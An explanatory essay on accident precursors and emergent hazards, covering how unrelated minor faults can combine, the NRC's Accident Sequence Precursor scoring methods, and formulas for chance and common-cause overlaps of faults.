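# Emergent hazards in complex systems: how precursors of present risks can combine into future ones

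## What an accident precursor is and what is claimed about combinations

An accident precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a possible accident sequence, where the rest of the sequence did not happen. Airlines, nuclear regulators and chemical companies collect reports of precursors because major accidents are too rare for them to learn much from. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their approach instructions and narrowly avoided hitting a mountain. The crew reported it, and the airline alerted its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew descending towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, made a similar mistake in similar conditions. No one had told them about the United flight. They flew into the same mountain, and everyone on board died. A National Academy of Engineering committee uses the case in *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) to argue that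 companies should share such reports with each other.

The TWA crash repeated a precursor almost exactly. A more ambitious argument is that largely unrelated precursors already on record can combine, as a system keeps changing, into hazards no one has yet seen, and that safeguards designed from today's records may miss them.

A hazard here is a condition that can lead to harm, alone or together with other conditions. A safeguard is equipment, a procedure or a rule meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm; engineers also call it a barrier or a mitigation. A near miss is a precursor in which events ran most of the way to an accident before a safeguard or luck stopped them. In *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, the nuclear safety consultant William Corcoran (2004) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light at a busy crossing and hits nobody. He also describes a real case at the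 Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, where a steam pipe broke while the workers it would have injured were at lunch.

Confluence means the presence of several precursors or changes at the same time in the same system. It need not do any harm, since two faults can coexist for years without affecting each other. An emergent hazard arises from the interaction of parts or changes and is not present in any one of them alone. Climate scientists use a closely equivalent term, "emergent risk". *Emergent Risks and Key Vulnerabilities* (Oppenheimer, Campos and colleagues, 2014), a chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, defines it as a risk that "arises from the interaction of phenomena in a complex system". The chapter's example is migration in response to climate change, which can leave the receiving region more exposed and more vulnerable.

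### Broad and narrow definitions of a precursor

The National Academy of Engineering's 2004 volume contains a narrow definition of a precursor and a broader one, and the difference matters for any argument about combinations. The organisers of its workshop asked participants to use the narrow one, which *A Note on Definitions* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) gives as "events in the accident chain". Corcoran quotes a fuller wording, in which a precursor is whatever must occur for an accident to occur in a given scenario. The organisers liked the narrow definition because it let people discuss how an organisation looks for precursors without counting the organisation itself as one. It excludes shifts in culture and management, as well as large events in the outside world, though some participants would have included both.

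In its summary report, the committee preferred to define precursors broadly, as the "conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". This includes standing conditions, natural events such as earthquakes and hurricanes, equipment failures, and human errors. The committee still treated general background conditions somewhat separately. A poor safety culture, for example, may make accidents more likely without being a step in any particular accident.

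Under the narrow definition, an event qualifies as a precursor only if someone can name the accident it would belong to. An event that could contribute to an accident nobody has imagined therefore does not qualify until that accident has happened. The US nuclear regulator's precursor programme counts conditions as well as events, but it also requires them to be elements of a postulated accident sequence. A broad definition at least lets people report something odd that fits no scenario.

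A broad definition of a precursor can bring in more reports than an organisation can handle. In the early 2000s the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American pilots and controllers, received about 2,900 reports a month and had the resources to log only 15 to 20 percent of them. Some organisations therefore set a severity threshold, such as the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that a high threshold or a very exact definition can keep serious events out of the record, "especially if they were not anticipated". It advised that even strict systems should allow people to report new and unexpected precursors that look severe.

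Corcoran's own definition is looser than either. For him a precursor is a situation with some but not all of the ingredients of a worse one, and he writes the relation as a sum:

accident = precursor + exacerbating factors − mitigating factors

There would have been an accident at the red light if a second car had been there, and at Millstone if there had been no lunch break. Listing the conditions that would have produced an accident is useful to investigators. It is less useful when one fault changes the effect of another, because the list is then not enough to predict the result. Most of the argument about emergent hazards concerns such cases.

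### Historic, diagnostic and prognostic search

The clearest account of where people can look for hazards comes from aviation. A European aviation safety initiative set up the Future Aviation Safety Team, an international group, in 1999, and its former members now carry on without a formal mandate. The team's handbook, *The FAST Approach to Discovering Aviation Futures and Associated Hazards* (2009), sorts hazards by whether they exist yet, whether they have caused an accident, and whether they are known. A hazard that does not exist yet cannot have caused an accident, so there are three kinds of unknown hazard, and the handbook gives a way of searching for each.

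| Search | Does it exist yet? | Has it caused an accident? | Is it known at the start? | What people study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historic | Yes | Yes | No | Past accidents and incidents |
| Diagnostic | Yes | No | No | Precursors in safety reports and operating data |
| Prognostic | No | No | No | Future changes inside and outside the system |

A successful search makes a hazard known, but somebody still has to act on it. For example, through diagnostic search, analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s while following at the prescribed distance. But the findings did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, as Tamuz (2004) recounts in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, and corrective action came only after several accidents.

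Smith, Roelen and den Hertog, three of the team's members, compare historic search to an autopsy, diagnostic search to a stethoscope and prognostic search to advice about how to live in *Aviation Safety Concerns for the Future* (2016). They add that changes deserve attention before anyone can link them to a danger, because a change is not a hazard in itself but may create one in combination with other changes or technologies.

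A hazard that could form from present-day precursors doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because its parts exist and may already be in the fault reports, but the combination does not exist yet. Diagnostic analysts search those reports for hazards that are already present. Prognostic teams look for future hazards, but they start from changes rather than from fault reports. Catching such a hazard early requires some of both approaches, using fault reports to look for hazards that could form later.

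### The claim as four premises

The argument that today's precursors can combine into new hazards rests on four premises, and each could be false while the others are true.

1. Faults that records now class as minor will persist or spread.
2. Some of them will coincide.
3. Some coincidences will have effects that the single faults do not have.
4. Safeguards fitted to single faults, or to the sequences of past accidents, need not stop those effects.

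Some faults certainly persist. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, pieces of insulating foam had struck the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions for which photographs existed, and NASA engineers and managers had come to regard the foam loss as unlikely to endanger the shuttle or as an acceptable risk. A record of faults that disappear soon after someone reports them would count against the premise. Such records exist. The National Academy of Engineering committee cites airlines whose routine analysis of flight data led to changes in training, procedures and equipment. A fall in the number of reports would not be enough because, as Tamuz points out, the count in a voluntary system goes up and down for reasons unrelated to the underlying danger.

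Suppose two independent faults are each present 1 percent of the time. In a single installation they overlap 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Across a thousand such installations, the overlaps total about 876 hours a year. It is therefore hard to deny that faults will coincide in a large fleet. A critic would have to show that the system is small, the faults are rare, and they overlap no more often than expected by chance. The last point can be checked against the records. Risk models often assume that two failures are independent, and if that assumption is wrong, precursors involving both will turn up more often than the model predicts.

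Libby Zion's death is a plain medical example of the third premise. She was 18 and died after taking a prescribed drug that interacted with an antidepressant she was already on. Her death shows that combined effects can be far worse than separate ones, but it isn't evidence of novelty, because the interaction was already in the medical literature. The climate chapter provides better evidence of novelty. Oppenheimer and colleagues found, with high confidence, that projections of risk generally left out interactions between sectors, and that including them revealed a variety of risks no one had previously assessed. This doesn't establish that machines or hospitals produce new interactions at a similar rate. Evidence against the premise would be a long run of investigations in which the separate effects of the faults added up to the whole outcome, or in which someone's risk model already included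 the combination.

The fourth premise is weaker than it may look, since it says "need not". *Updating Mental Models of Risk* (Schoonover, 2025) gives the example of the US federal flood insurance programme, which still relies on historical floodplain maps that underestimate future flooding as the climate changes. *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), by a committee of the National Academies, considers changes so novel that nobody can extrapolate their effect on safety from current data. These changes may create new hazards and also disrupt the safeguards against old ones. For instance, today's safety monitoring relies partly on pilots to notice and report problems, but a highly automated aircraft may have no pilot on board.

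Counter-evidence would be cases in which safeguards stopped sequences of events their designers had never considered. Some near misses are such cases, which makes precursor records hard to interpret. When an unusual combination of faults occurs and no accident follows, one engineer can reasonably take it as a warning and another as proof that the defences work.

The first two premises are fairly safe to assume for a large, long-lived system. Most of the worthwhile disagreement is about how often the third holds and which safeguards the fourth applies to.

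### Three cases that look alike

People often confuse three ways in which minor faults can end in disaster. A hypothetical block of flats can illustrate how they differ. Each flat has a gas boiler, a flue that carries away the boiler's exhaust, including carbon monoxide, and a carbon monoxide alarm. An inspector checks the flues once a year. The owner logs four kinds of problem: blocked flues, dead alarm batteries, window vents that tenants have taped over to keep out draughts, and kitchen fans that jam at full speed. The owner treats the taped vents and jammed fans as nuisances.

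*An accident can complete a known sequence.* For three autumns in a row, leaves block the flue in a flat, fumes gather, and the alarm wakes the tenant. Each time, the owner only clears the leaves. In the fourth year the alarm's battery is dead and the tenant dies. Anyone who had read a log of the earlier incidents could have described the accident in advance. In Corcoran's terms, the accident is the earlier precursor without its mitigating factor, the working alarm.

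*Known faults coincide by bad luck.* Now suppose the owner is careful. Flues rarely block, batteries rarely run down, and repairs follow quickly. One night, both faults still occur in the same flat. The physical sequence is the same one that killed the first tenant, but this time there was no annual warning, and the owner had reason to think the coincidence very unlikely. Whether that judgement was sensible depends on how many flats there are and whether something, such as a winter without maintenance staff, makes both faults more likely at the same time.

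*A previously undescribed kind of failure appears.* In a third flat, the flue is clear and the boiler is in good order, but the tenant has taped over the vents and the kitchen fan has jammed at full speed. The fan pulls air out of the sealed room, and replacement air comes in through the flue, the only opening left, carrying the boiler's exhaust with it. Neither problem is dangerous by itself or obviously connected with the boiler. Heating engineers know this effect well, but it is new to everyone in the invented building, since novelty of this sort always depends on what particular people know.

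The last two have popular names. Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, connects the perfect storm with aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in events that people understand, and the black swan with epistemic uncertainty, which is a gap in what they know. She complains that organisations use both phrases as excuses to wait for an accident before doing anything. The remedies differ, because an owner worried about bad luck can estimate the odds and add a second alarm, but can't estimate the odds of air coming down a flue without having heard that it can happen.

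The building also shows where the fourth premise holds. The annual inspection checks for one known fault, so the inspector would pass the third flat. The alarm responds to the gas however it got into the room, so with a good battery it would still wake the tenant. Safeguards that act late, on the harm itself, can work against causes nobody has listed.

Corcoran would probably object that the third flat did have precursors, since the tape and the fan were both in the log. He argues that accidents without precursors are rare, and that when an accident seems to come from nowhere, it is because no one recognised its precursors. His definition is so loose that this is almost true automatically, because almost any accident has some ingredient that existed beforehand. The claim is little help to the owner when the log holds hundreds of taped vents and noisy fans. A report that a tenant gets headaches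 whenever the fan is running would be far more useful, because the combination would already be having an effect. Saleh, Saltmarsh and colleagues (2013), in *Accident precursors, near misses, and warning signs*, describe precursors as chances to find accident sequences that analysts had overlooked, and the headache is one of these.

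## How a precursor is scored

The owner of the invented flats has a log but cannot tell which entries matter most. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has addressed this problem since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts calculate how likely individual events at working plants were to lead to reactor core damage.

The method comes from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways failures could combine into an accident and give each a probability. The first such assessment for commercial nuclear power, the *Reactor Safety Study*, appeared in 1975. In 1978 the Lewis Committee, which had reviewed the study, recommended the same kind of analysis for "potentially significant sequences and precursors, as they appear", according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). In March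 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling and suffered severe core damage. Work on the precursor programme began that June. In January 1980 the Rogovin report, from NRC's special inquiry into the accident, called on the whole industry to evaluate its operating experience systematically.

Sattison (2004) argues in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the timing had a drawback. Officials urgently wanted to know whether the records contained other potential Three Mile Islands, so analysts concentrated on how close each event had come to core damage. They paid less attention to ranking types of precursor by how often they occur. Ranking by frequency would have picked out common, minor faults, which have the most chances to coincide.

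### From plant report to risk model

American law requires plants to report any departure from their licence terms and any failure or degradation of a safety function. The commission also stations inspectors permanently at every plant, and Sattison considers compliance virtually absolute. That is a large advantage over airlines' voluntary reporting schemes.

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory read the reports and keep those that meet at least one of five criteria:

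- an unplanned reactor shutdown (a "trip") with complications
- an event that can start a core damage accident, such as a coolant leak or the loss of outside power
- the failure of a safety system or one of its parallel trains
- a plant's own estimate that the risk reached one in a million
- anything else that, in the reviewer's experience, could have led to core damage

About 85 percent of reports meet none of these criteria. An analyst reviews the rest and can often rule out a case quickly with a rough calculation based on pessimistic assumptions. The analyst also rules out a case if the equipment could still have done its job, or if it was out of service for less time than the licence allows.

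Analysts map the surviving events onto a computer model of the plant, which consists at the top level of event trees. Each tree starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, and forks at each safeguard that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure. Every path ends with the core either safe or damaged. Beneath each fork, a fault tree breaks the safeguard down into the pumps, valves, power supplies and human actions it needs. In the programme's early years, two generic sets of trees, one for each main reactor type, covered the whole American fleet. Analysts have used plant-specific models for events from 1994 onward.

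The analyst marks in the model whatever failed during the event, allowing for the chance that the crew could have repaired it in time. Other failures that might have contributed keep their ordinary probabilities, according to an NRC conference paper, *An interpretation of accident precursor data*. The software then recalculates the chance of core damage. If the result looks wrong, or the event involved something the model lacks, the analyst changes the model and runs it again. Scoring an event therefore also tests the model, and Sattison argues that when a noteworthy event fits nowhere on the trees, the risk model itself may be inadequate.

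The commission has a separate procedure for judging how serious a plant operator's failings were, and normally assesses them one at a time. In the precursor programme, analysts include everything that was wrong at the time, whoever was at fault, as well as equipment that was out for planned maintenance. This makes the programme one of the few places where anyone routinely works out how serious several simultaneous faults are in combination.

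### Two kinds of score

The score depends on whether an initiating event happened. If it did, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, or CCDP:

CCDP = probability of core damage, given the initiating event and the failures observed with it

If equipment was merely out of order for a while, and nothing called on it, they calculate an increase in core damage probability, written ΔCDP:

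ΔCDP = probability of core damage during the period with the fault − probability during the same period without it

An event that scores at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) is a precursor. The NRC classes a precursor as "important" at 10⁻⁴ and "significant" at 10⁻³, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. When a reactor trips while equipment is already degraded, analysts make both calculations and use the higher result.

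The threshold for initiating events can be higher than 10⁻⁶, because it rises to the plant's own score for an unrecoverable loss of feedwater or of the condenser, whichever is greater. In March 2024 a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped. The event scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it does not count as a precursor.

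A hypothetical plant has two emergency generators, either of which can keep the core cool if outside power fails. Each generator has a 0.02 chance of failing when needed. If neither runs, the crew has a 0.05 chance of not restoring power in time to save the core.

One night a storm cuts the outside power while one generator is already broken. Core damage now requires the other generator to fail and the crew to be too slow:

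CCDP = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 = 10⁻³

That is just enough for a significant precursor.

Now suppose there is no storm, but a routine test reveals that one generator could not have run at any time in the past 30 days. Outside power fails 0.03 times a year at this site, so the chance of a failure in those 30 days was 0.03 × 30/365, or about 0.0025. With the fault, the probability of core damage was about 0.0025 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 2.47 × 10⁻⁶. With both generators in order it would have been fifty times smaller, about 0.05 × 10⁻⁶. The difference is the score:

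ΔCDP ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁶

The score measures how near the plant came to core damage on that occasion, so it is a poor guide to how bad the underlying fault was. The same broken generator has produced scores that differ by a factor of about 400 solely because of the weather, though the fault should concern a maintenance manager equally in both cases.

The score also depends on every assumption in the model. Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 gives the probability that both generators fail only if they fail independently. At the Robinson plant in South Carolina in 1971, workers remounted the oil pressure switches of both generators on a wall about 15 feet away. Air trapped in the lines and cold, thick oil lowered the pressure at the switches, so neither generator would keep running.

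A correct score can still seem low given what happens later. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, eighteen months before the same thing happened at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse event scores 10⁻³, the minimum for a significant precursor.

### Windowed events

NRC calls it a "windowed event" when two or more pieces of safety equipment are unable to work during overlapping periods. The overlap can matter far more than either fault alone. Suppose the second generator at the invented plant was disassembled for maintenance on 5 of the 30 days. On those days, a power failure would have led to core damage unless the crew restored power in time, so they contribute about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ to the score. The other 25 days contribute about 0.2 × 10⁻⁵. The total is more than nine times the score without the maintenance, and the 5 days of overlap account for about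 nine-tenths of it.

Analysts usually find an overlap by working backwards from separate reports. In September 1984 an operator's error tripped the LaSalle 1 reactor in Illinois. Later that day a test showed that one emergency cooling system was unavailable. Nine days after the trip, another test found that a valve in the system for removing leftover heat would not open. Both systems may have been unusable when the reactor tripped, and the combined event scored 2 × 10⁻³.

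The model already includes some chance that any given component is out for maintenance, so an analyst who adds a known maintenance period counts the same downtime twice. In NRC's example, a generator was broken for three months, and its partner was out for maintenance for 15 hours of that time. The model already includes about 32 hours, so no adjustment is necessary. If the generator was instead broken for 15 days and its partner was out for seven of those days, the model's allowance of a few hours is clearly too low. The analyst then splits the period in two, scores the parts separately and adds the scores.

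NRC acknowledges that its search for overlaps has limits. Analysts review a plant's other reports from at most a year before the event, and usually from a shorter period. If they finish an analysis before the plant files a report that would have revealed an overlap, they do not reopen it, though the later report gets its own check if it passes screening. The most serious limit is that plants do not normally report the failure of one train in a system that has several. Analysts try to fill this gap with inspection reports and conversations with regional staff.

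The gap matters because the argument about combinations supposes that faults such as single-train failures in two different systems will coincide, and each of these is too minor to report. Even with better reporting, an analyst can find an overlap and miss its effect if the model doesn't connect the two components. In the block of flats, the log would show that the taped vents and the jammed fan overlapped, but a model with no path from the fan to the flue would give the combination no extra score.

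### From scores to an accident rate

Core damage is so rare that counting accidents gives a very uncertain rate. Precursor scores offer more data. If ten events each had a one-in-ten chance of ending in core damage, an analyst can treat them as one expected accident. The simplest estimator adds up the scores and divides by the years of operation:

estimated accident frequency = sum of the conditional probabilities ÷ total reactor-years

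A few high-scoring events dominate such a sum. If a fleet has 1,000 reactor-years of operation, with one precursor at 10⁻², ten at 10⁻⁴ and a hundred at 10⁻⁶, the scores add up to 0.0111, giving a frequency of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The precursor at 10⁻² accounts for 90 percent of that total.

The programme's first estimate of this kind appeared in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), by Minarick and Kukielka, two engineers who worked for the contractor Science Applications at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They started with about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, chose 529 for detailed review, and identified 169 precursors, of which they judged 52 significant. They estimated the frequency of severe core damage at between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of a hundred reactors would have one such accident every two to six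 years.

The risk assessments published by then averaged about 3 × 10⁻⁴, roughly a tenth as much. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, assembled a team to check the work and announced within months that the estimate was thirty times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, a memo by the commission's head of research (Minogue, 1983), lists the institute's reasons. It objected that the generic event trees did not reflect the equipment plants had, that the calculations gave operators too little credit for improvising, and that some of the failures were irrelevant to core damage.

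Those objections are fair, but the industry team also made two choices that lowered its figure. It counted reactor-years into 1982 without adding any precursors from 1979 to 1982, so the extra years could only lower the rate. It also took credit for repairs that plants made after Three Mile Island. That is reasonable in a forecast of the 1980s, but Minarick and Kukielka were estimating how dangerous the 1970s had been, which later repairs don't affect. After the reviews, the contractors lowered their range by less than a quarter, to between 1.3 × 10⁻³ and 3.5 × 10⁻³.

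Minogue tried to reconcile the two sides by leaving out the three worst events. These were Three Mile Island, a cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, and an instrument power failure at Rancho Seco in California in 1978 that let the steam generators boil dry. Without them, he wrote, the precursor estimate and the risk assessments were "not inconsistent", and he assumed that plants had effectively fixed the causes. His argument depends heavily on that assumption. Fixing three known causes lowers the future accident rate only if no comparable fourth cause remains, and the risk assessments could not be relied on to rule one out, because the precursor data were supposed to check them.

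Three Mile Island alone supplied about half of the original estimate because it was counted at 100 percent, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge centre responsible for the original study, warned in its preface that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

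Both sides trusted the ranking of events more than the estimated rate of core damage. Minogue called core damage frequency the programme's least reliable result, because it lies furthest along the event tree and so depends most on extrapolation. The failure rate for the auxiliary feedwater system, a crucial backup, was based on just eight events. In *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), a second team at Science Applications, found the scores reasonable for ranking events but described the summed frequency as only a "semi-quantitative indicator" of past performance. Their criticism of that figure is somewhat more credible because they were reviewing their own company's work.

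Sattison gives a much lower frequency for 1980 and 1981, 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.3 × 10⁻³ for the earlier period. Precursors were about as common as before but less severe. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's follow-up study, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, attributes the fall partly to lower rates of initiating events and equipment failures, though not all of these decreases were statistically significant.

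### Why adding the scores counts too much

Minogue also listed double counting among the method's unsolved problems. The invented plant shows how it arises. Over a million reactor-years, the plant would lose outside power 30,000 times. The analyst marks failed generators as failed, but assigns the usual 0.02 chance of failure to each generator that worked, since it might have failed.

| What the generators do | Number of outages | Score for each | Accidents implied |
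|---|---|---|---|
| Both run | 28,812 | 0.00002 | 0.58 |
| One fails | 1,176 | 0.001 | 1.18 |
| Both fail | 12 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Total | 30,000 | | 2.35 |

The expected number of accidents is 0.6, because an accident requires both generators to fail (12 times) and the crew to be too slow (5 percent of the time). The sum is almost four times too high because the analyst took account of every failure but ignored the successes. If the analyst had instead given every outage the plant's ordinary score of 0.00002, whatever the generators did, the total would have been exactly 0.6. Scoring only the outages in which both generators failed would also have given 0.6. These are alternative estimates of the same accidents, so adding them together counts those accidents repeatedly. Scoring the generators that tests find broken between outages adds another estimate.

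The score of an individual event is still sound, because an analyst estimating how close the plant came to core damage can reasonably suppose that a working generator might have failed. Adding such scores together, however, causes problems.

Other biases lower the total, but they do not predictably cancel the ones that raise it. Reviewers can miss precursors during screening, and in the 1970s and 1980s they usually discarded failures that left a backup available. The NRC now thinks the counts for those decades are probably too low, because such failures can exceed the 10⁻⁶ threshold.

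Vicki Bier, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin, did much of the work on better estimators. She surveyed the field in *Statistical Methods for the Use of Accident Precursor Data* (1993), then tested several estimators by simulation with Woojune Yi in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* (1995). In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true accident rate, which is unknown for real reactors, and can see how far each estimator misses it.

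In one group of repairs, which are Bayesian, the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each failure probability and revises it as evidence arrives. Successes also count as evidence, such as a generator that starts. The analyst then calculates the accident frequency from the revised probabilities instead of from separate scores. At the commission, Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) developed a Bayesian estimate of core damage frequency from precursor data in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*.

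Dependence between failures is harder to fix. Bier and Yi (1995) addressed it in *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*, and *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) proposes using copulas. A copula joins separate probability distributions into one, so an analyst can specify how strongly two failures are linked without changing the estimate for either alone. The paper's example is a safety system that has one failure probability in normal conditions and another during an accident. Nearly all the data come from tests in normal conditions, so the link between the two probabilities largely determines how much an analyst can learn from those tests about failure during an accident.

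The approach has spread beyond reactors. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (2013) applies it to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, although one accident is not enough to show that the method's estimates are accurate. These statistical corrections help analysts use the data on known sequences properly, but the estimate still leaves out any interaction that is missing from the model. Modarres, Martz and Kaminskiy reviewed the programme's methods in *The Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* (1996) and concluded that the programme was useful but that its results needed to be interpreted more carefully.

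### What the recent figures show

American nuclear plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Screening left 24 for analysis, and nine of those were precursors. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists a tenth, which came from an inspection finding at a plant that had filed no report. Analysts count precursors by reactor, so one faulty generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted as two of the ten.

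There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. Neither the rate of precursors nor an index of their combined risk shows a statistically significant trend over the decade. The most concerning result is that generator failures were involved in 16 precursors in three years, equalling the record from 1990 to 1992. The NRC found no new ways for components to fail and no change in the likelihood of accident sequences.

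The NRC released its 2025 annual report on 16 June 2026. It separately told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria for an abnormal occurrence, a category that includes significant precursors. The most recent of the four significant precursors since 1990 dates from 2002, when inspectors found severe damage to the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse.

NRC infers from the flat trend that plants are managing risk effectively and that its own oversight works. The long-term record supports at least part of this. Analysts now identify single-train failures that their predecessors ignored, and they have included earthquakes since 2018 and high winds since 2020. Finding fewer precursors despite this broader scope suggests a real improvement, although Sattison warned in 2004 that the methods had changed too much for anyone to read overall trends from the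 programme's reports. The record is also evidence against a crude version of the combination argument, in which minor faults accumulate until the system fails, because the faults serious enough to score are not accumulating in American reactors.

The flat trend over the last decade is weaker evidence, because the test may simply have had too little data to detect a change, and the total risk depends mostly on two events. If the underlying rate of such events had doubled from two per decade to four, there would still be a 24 percent chance of seeing two or fewer. The only statistically significant decline, for boiling-water reactors, was barely significant, and the analysts tested nine trends. With nine independent tests, there is a 37 percent chance that at least one will look significant when nothing has changed.

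Minogue also found no new types of accident sequence in 1983, when he compared the eight most serious precursors of 1980 and 1981 with the existing risk assessments. Yet several involved "unique and unusual failures and interactions", and he thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to foresee all of those. An earlier precursor, the overcooling of the Rancho Seco reactor in 1978, arguably did belong to a new class of accident. On this evidence, when something new happens in a reactor, it is usually a new way for a familiar sequence to come about. A new mechanism can still matter because it can make the sequence far more likely than modelled.

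For 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors and left another 53 potentially significant events unscored because they were impractical to analyse or lacked enough information. By 1997 no such events remained, according to Sattison, after plant-specific models with more initiating events had replaced the cruder trees. Analysts still set aside five events that year as "interesting", a label for unusual failures that could threaten core cooling but would not usually count as precursors. These unscored events are a good place to start looking for early signs of a new kind of accident.

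## How often separate faults overlap

NRC analysts can't tell from a single windowed event whether the two faults coincided by chance or because something links them. They would need to know how many overlaps to expect by chance. Reliability engineers have a standard way to estimate that number when faults are rare and independent, meaning that the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the other.

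### Overlaps by chance

Suppose one condition arises λ₁ times a year and lasts τ₁ years each time, and another arises λ₂ times a year and lasts τ₂ years. The first is then present for a fraction λ₁τ₁ of the time, and the second for λ₂τ₂. An overlap begins if the second arises while the first is present, which happens λ₂ × λ₁τ₁ times a year. It also begins if the first arises while the second is present, which happens λ₁ × λ₂τ₂ times a year. The sum is the total rate:

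rate of pair overlaps = λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂)

A triple overlap begins when the last condition arises and the other two are already there. If the third comes last, the rate is λ₃ × λ₁τ₁ × λ₂τ₂. Adding the cases in which the first or the second comes last gives:

rate of triple overlaps = λ₁λ₂λ₃(τ₁τ₂ + τ₁τ₃ + τ₂τ₃)

Singh's *Methods of Quantitative Reliability Analysis* gives an example of two parts that each fail once in 20 years on average and take 10 hours to repair. Both are out of order together only about once in 175,000 years. For a single pair of promptly repaired parts, chance overlaps are hardly worth worrying about.

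Overlaps matter much more in a system with many possible faults. If conditions each arise once every two years (λ = 0.5) and last 0.05 years, or about 18 days, any given pair overlaps 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025 times a year, or once in 40 years. Any given triple overlaps about once in 1,070 years. But ten conditions can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190.

| Conditions | Possible pairs | Pair overlaps a year | Possible triples | Triple overlaps a year |
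|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1.1 | 120 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 190 | 4.8 | 1,140 | 1.1 |

Doubling the list multiplies the pair overlaps by more than four and the triple overlaps by more than nine, although no single fault has become more common or slower to fix. An organisation that keeps adding equipment can therefore hold every individual fault rate steady and still see many more coincidences. (The figures are 5 to 7 percent too high, because the formulas ignore the fact that a condition can't arise again while it is already present.)

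If prevention makes every fault arise half as often, two faults overlap a quarter as often. If faster repair makes every fault last half as long, overlaps are only halved in number, but each one is also half as long. Either change therefore cuts the total time with both faults present to a quarter. If an accident also needs some later event, such as a storm that cuts the power, the risk depends on that total time, and faster repair is as good as prevention. Prevention is better if the harm happens as soon as the two faults overlap, because the risk then depends on the number of overlaps.

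The formula adds the two durations, so the longer-lasting fault matters more. Suppose one fault lasts a day and the other 100 days. Halving the shorter duration reduces overlaps by about half a percent, while halving the longer one reduces them by almost half. An owner with limited time should therefore look for dead alarm batteries, which can go unnoticed for months, before working on fixing noisy fans more quickly.

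Most overlaps are harmless. Singh gives the example of a network with two parallel routes, each with two parts in a row, and a fifth part connecting the routes in the middle. Of the ten possible pairs of failures, only two block the network, the pair at the entrance and the pair at the exit. Eight of the ten triples block it. Six of those contain one of the two dangerous pairs, but in the other two, no pair would block the network without the third failure.

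Singh notes that engineers generally ignore combinations above a certain size because their probability may be negligible. This is reasonable for a few well-maintained parts but harder to justify for twenty conditions like those in the table, where a triple overlap begins about once a year.

Fault rates are unreliable when they come from voluntary reports. In *The Opportunity of Precursors*, Bagian (2004) describes a thirtyfold rise in reporting at his own organisation, the US Department of Veterans Affairs, after it defined which acts it would treat as blameworthy. He could not prove that the definitions caused the rise. If reports of two faults both rose thirtyfold while the faults stayed equally common, the overlap rate calculated by multiplying their reported rates would rise 900-fold.

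Under-reporting has the opposite effect. Bagian's department received a report of a patient pinned to an MRI scanner by "sandbags" that contained magnetic particles. It had no earlier reports of that kind, so the apparent rate was close to zero. When staff visited hospitals, they found that similar problems were common, such as pens and paper clips flying out of people's pockets.

### Common causes

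The formulas so far assume that safeguards fail independently, which is often untrue. A common cause is a single condition that disables several supposedly independent safeguards. One example is the relocation of the oil pressure switches at the Robinson plant.

The simplest way to allow for common causes is the beta-factor model. An engineer starts with the probability Q that a safeguard fails, and assumes that a share β of its failures comes from causes that disable its partner too. The rest are independent:

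probability that both fail = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose each of two safeguards fails with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from causes that disable both, the probability is about 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, almost eleven times as high. Shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of that probability, so making each safeguard more reliable without addressing them would reduce it very little.

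If failures were independent, adding a third safeguard of the same kind would reduce the chance of total failure from one in 10,000 to one in a million. In the beta-factor model, it reduces the chance only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. The model's estimate is too pessimistic for many real systems. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software manual, explains, the model assumes that a common cause always disables every component in the group, but a real common cause might leave the third safeguard working.

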